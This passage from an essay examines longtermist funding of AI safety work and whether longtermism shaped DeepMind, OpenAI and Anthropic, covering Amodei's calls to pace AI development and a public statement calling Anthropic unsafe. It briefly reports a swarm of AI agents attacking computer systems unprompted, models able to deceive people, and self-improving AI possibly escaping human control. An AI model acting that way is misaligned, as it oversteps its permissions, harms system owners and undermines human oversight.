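Many people who work on AI risk depend directly or indirectly on money from Moskovitz and Tuna. Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, which organised the May 2023 statement on extinction. Critics worry that this dependence makes researchers choose subjects their funder likes and keep quiet about its mistakes. After publishing with Kemp, Cremer wrote that senior scholars had privately warned them that people who criticised central figures in effective altruism could lose funding.

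Berger answers that the grantees, and his own staff, disagree profoundly about how likely a catastrophe is and how to prevent one. As a sign of how widely his grantees differ, he cites a study that found language models could help people with little training to develop new pathogens, and a RAND paper that found existing models didn't increase the risk of a biological attack. Open Philanthropy's capacity-building team also says it looks for future "partners, critics, and grantees".

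This shows that people can accept the funding and still reach unwelcome conclusions about particular dangers. It is weaker evidence about people who reject the whole approach. Grant records can't settle the matter, because they don't include proposals that people never wrote for fear of refusal.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has gone further in letting other views influence its grants. In 2025 it had panels for fairness and freedom alongside its main one. Grants included $170,000 for a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell and $166,000 for a team at Rethink Priorities, the organisation whose figures made campaigns for hens look better than projects to prevent extinction. The three fairness evaluators recommended only $1.8 million in grants, slightly less than the fund had expected, while the three freedom evaluators recommended $14 million, several times more than expected.

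The circle of evaluators is small too. Nate Soares, who wants a global ban on advanced AI, sat on the main panel in a round that recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he is president. (His panel accounted for only $46,000 of that, and the freedom panel for nearly all the rest.)

A more ordinary danger of depending on a few donors is that they can change their minds or lose their money. FTX's grantees saw their donor collapse within a week. FTX's promises of money had also led other funders to lower their standards. Open Philanthropy had helped to buy Wytham Abbey, a conference venue near Oxford, when money seemed plentiful, and later asked the owner to sell it. According to Longterm Wiki, Good Ventures has since stopped funding a few areas, and Berger responded by pointing out the risks of having a single funder, particularly for work on catastrophes.

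Funders have tried to reduce this dependence. More than a quarter of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 money was conditional on other people also donating. Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, about a fifth of its total. But most of the outside money it raised before 2025 went to global health, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, and global health already had many other donors.

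Small donors have not made much difference. Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund attracted more than 2,000 of them but granted only about $3.5 million in four years. Longview says it is closing the fund in 2026 because it thinks it is better at advising major donors.

Coefficient has also made its decisions faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator, and Coefficient approved $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. This is sensible if only a few years are left to prepare for powerful AI. It also makes each grantmaker's judgement more important, since a researcher whom Coefficient turns down has few other funders to turn to. For example, in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had a tenth as much money for all its causes as Coefficient had for AI.

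## How far has longtermism shaped AI developers?

Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, has also invested in AI developers, including DeepMind, now owned by Google, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Critics see such cases as part of a pattern. Torres and Gebru argue in their TESCREAL thesis that longtermism and six related movements helped start the race for AGI and still help justify it.

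Longtermists could have influenced who founded and funded AI companies, what executives say about risk, or what engineers build and delay. Evidence of one kind of influence isn't evidence of the others, since a company might get its first funding from a longtermist and then behave like any other business.

### Who started the companies?

DeepMind started in London in 2010 and OpenAI in 2015, before MacAskill proposed the word "longtermism" in 2017. Any influence on their founders must have come from older ideas, such as Bostrom's work on existential risk. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, told the website LessWrong in 2011 that he considered AI the biggest risk of the century. That worry doesn't require longtermism, since anyone who hoped to be alive in 2050 could have shared it.

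Journalists disagree about whether Tallinn worried about AI before he invested in it. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* (2023) reports that he invested because he thought AI was a threat, and wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". But Fortune (2020) reports that investing in DeepMind first made him worry. If that is right, the worry can't explain that investment. His role at DeepMind was also small. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he pointed out that he had missed the first funding round and that his fund ended up with about 1% of the company.

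In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) promised to develop AI in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole", without having to make a profit. The announcement warns that the damage from human-level AI could be as hard to imagine as the benefits, but doesn't mention extinction or future generations. It also says AI should be as widely distributed as possible. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted that sentence as ending "as is possible safely", but the version now on OpenAI's website leaves out "safely".

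The founders' private emails give more evidence of their motives. In May 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so he would prefer "someone other than Google" to develop it first. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes this email and others in which Musk worried about what would happen if DeepMind won. In an email that November, which OpenAI later published, Altman proposed requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

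In 2017 two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". Most people wouldn't want to live under a dictatorship, though a longtermist would have a special reason to fear one that might never end. These founders seem to have been thinking mainly about which of their rivals might become the dictator.

The most quoted link between AI developers and longtermism is Musk's description of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* as "a close match for my philosophy". The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* treats this endorsement as important evidence of the movement's influence. But the book came out in 2022, seven years after Musk helped to found OpenAI, so it can't have been his reason for doing so. He may well have held similar views already, but his praise for the book is weak evidence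 of why he helped to found the company.

The connection is much stronger at Anthropic. Seven former OpenAI employees, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, founded it in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*) that the founders left mainly because they didn't trust OpenAI's leaders to take safety seriously, although some also mentioned personal conflicts between Amodei and Altman. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. In 2022 Bankman-Fried's FTX bought a stake for about $500 million. Without these people and their money, Anthropic might not exist, or might be a very different company.

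However, most people who work on AI safety, and even many effective altruists, could have joined for the sake of people alive today. The companies also soon needed far more money than worried donors could give. OpenAI announced $1 billion in commitments, but as a non-profit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from others, according to Fortune (2024). Musk had wanted to announce the larger figure because $100 million would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", and he later wrote that OpenAI needed billions a year. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, whereas Semafor put Tallinn's investments in all his startups at just over $100 million.

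Google and Facebook would have built powerful AI without help from longtermists. But people who feared AI added competitors to the race and probably made it faster. Altman's email shows how this could happen, since someone who thinks a technology is both dangerous and unstoppable has a reason to build it before a rival does.

### How does Amodei argue now?

Amodei has explained his reasons for building AI at greater length than most company heads. His essay that sounds most like longtermism, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), takes its title from a question in Carl Sagan's *Contact* about how an alien civilisation survived its technological adolescence without destroying itself. Amodei calls the arrival of powerful AI a rite of passage that will "test who we are as a species", after which civilisation might reach adulthood. This is close to the time of perils hypothesis, but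 Amodei uses it to introduce the dangers of the next few years, not to calculate what the future is worth. He also criticises people who think about AI risk in a "quasi-religious way".

In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to slow down, giving two new reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement), which could outrun people's ability to control them. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be terrible but far short of extinction, and a longtermist wouldn't usually start with a harm of that size.

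*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, begins with Amodei's interest in curing disease. He trained as a biologist and hoped to find treatments for illnesses that had affected him and his family, then moved into AI in 2014 because he thought it would speed up that work. In the September essay, he mentions that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. The November essay goes on to explain why AI is dangerous and why he still thinks people should build it.

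| Amodei's reason | How much it matters to people alive today | How much it matters for the long-term future |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty | A great deal, especially to people who are old, ill or poor | Little, if the cures would come a few years later anyway |
| People could use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons | A great deal | A great deal only if civilisation might not recover |
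| Developers could lose control of AI | A great deal | A great deal, because the loss could be permanent |
| Authoritarian states could build powerful AI first | A great deal to people they might rule or attack | Even more, if they could then keep power forever |

When he sets out these reasons, Amodei doesn't appeal to people who might be born in the distant future. Someone who counts only living people could accept all four. That person could accept the first much more easily than a longtermist could, as Bostrom's work on timing showed.

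Longtermism could make the most difference to the argument about authoritarian states. Suppose, using invented numbers, that slowing down for a year would lower the chance of AI killing everyone by two percentage points but raise the chance of an authoritarian state dominating the world by five. If living under that state would be a tenth as bad as death, people alive today should want to slow down, because the added risk of dictatorship would be only as bad as half a point of extinction risk. A longtermist who thinks the state would rule forever and waste nine-tenths of humanity's potential would count it as 4.5 points, and would want to keep going. Someone who only wants humanity to last would slow down, since people would survive under the dictatorship.

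Longtermism can strengthen the case for a national race as well as the case for caution. But when Amodei says that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", he doesn't make the argument about permanence. An American general with no interest in the far future could say the same thing, because people have wanted their country to stay ahead of its enemies for much more ordinary reasons.

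### Do the companies act on what they say?

Amodei wants to slow AI down without stopping it. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because using the weak models of the time to study the dangers of later ones would have been like using bacteria to study human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn much more from them. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

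This is close to Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and the delay is about what his models recommend at a 20% risk for people who care only about themselves. But Amodei may still care about the long term, because a longtermist who would rather wait decades might also ask for one or two years if governments and rivals would never agree to more.

Anthropic has so far delayed its own work by much less. In the November essay, Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If safety research removes a tenth of the risk each year, a year's delay would lower a 20% risk to 18%, while a delay of two or three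 days would lower it to about 19.99%.

Commercial rivalry is a better explanation for such a short delay than any view about future generations. A company that stops for a year could lose its customers and its best researchers, and its rivals might carry on. If the risk were 20%, someone who counted only living people would want a delay longer than six weeks, and a longtermist would want a much longer one.

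In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf also suspects a commercial motive for the call to slow down. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, had just had two profitable quarters in a row, and was telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. A company in that position has an obvious interest in everyone slowing down together. Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's worries are sincere, but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. Scientific American describes similar doubts among researchers, one of whom accuses the big companies of jumping on a "hype train" about self-improving AI.

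Altman and Musk also welcomed Amodei's proposal, although their companies were behind. Their support counts a little against the idea that only the leader would benefit, but all three companies might like to spend less on racing each other. Some of what Amodei wants would burden Anthropic. He supports letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and he told Congress not to stop states from passing stricter laws. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei also opposes weakening the rules that make companies pay for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that wanted only profit would probably not ask for all of this.

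Amodei hopes to create a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and other companies copy them to attract staff and customers. He says that he asks people who turn down other companies to join Anthropic to explain which of its practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He accepts that this works better when Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, a writer who worries that AI could kill everyone, replies that Anthropic's standards are still far too low, so other companies copy both the inadequate precautions and the racing.

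This disagreement doesn't depend on longtermism. Suppose other companies copy practices from Anthropic, which lowers a 20% risk to 18%, but competition from Anthropic brings superintelligence a year closer. If another year of research would have lowered the risk by the same amount, the two effects cancel out. Judging whether Anthropic makes humanity safer requires estimating both effects, and nobody has measured either.

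### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares started trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that it "could concentrate power and escape human control". It also says the company uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, has quietly weakened its promises, and lobbies for rules that suit it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed the statement.

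In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety objects that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as one of its main advantages, as Constantin reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026). It also objects that in February Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, by dropping its promises to pause even if rivals didn't. Anthropic had made that kind of promise when it was much smaller, so the change is the statement's best evidence that commercial pressure can override a concern for survival.

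The signers include people with opposing views on AI. Nate Soares wants a global ban on advanced AI, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI as fast as possible. Torres signed, and so did several people from the community that Torres attacks. Other signers include Huw Price, the psychologist Steven Pinker, the head of an authors' guild, and moral philosophers such as Jeff McMahan and Niko Kolodny. Geoffrey Irving, whose organisation received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, also signed. At least in his case, money from a funder with longtermist roots didn't prevent public criticism of a company with similar roots.

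Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told reporters that the signers "disagree on almost everything" but see the danger in "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This resembles Torres's complaint about longtermists, that people who believe they are saving the future can excuse almost anything. But a company can convince itself that its dominance is the greater good without longtermism, because saving the eight billion people alive today or curing cancer is already a very great good.

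The statement shows that people can condemn an AI company together without agreeing about future generations. It is weaker evidence that they can do so out of concern for human survival, because it never mentions extinction. Someone could sign because they fear losing control of AI, don't want one company to have so much power, or think Anthropic is dishonest. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa signed, although he had told Scientific American that he didn't "really see the cause for concern" about self-improving AI. The statement also doesn't propose any particular law. Verdon would presumably not have signed a call for a ban, nor Soares a call for faster progress.

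Some of Anthropic's other critics do talk about survival. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the company, resigned in September because he thought AI could cause human extinction. On the day of the share sale, he spoke outside the company's headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on self-improving AI. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". People can make and understand these criticisms without having any opinion about trillions of possible future people.

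Anthropic's reply doesn't mention those people either. A spokesperson told Nolan, in response to critics generally, that the company wants to show that "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially", and that it remains true to its original vision. Amodei defends the company more fully in his essay, published twelve days after the statement. He argues that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, and that its existence lowers the overall risk. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Its critics want to know what evidence would convince it, especially now that it has dropped its promises to pause on its own and has shareholders who paid $81 billion for it to continue.
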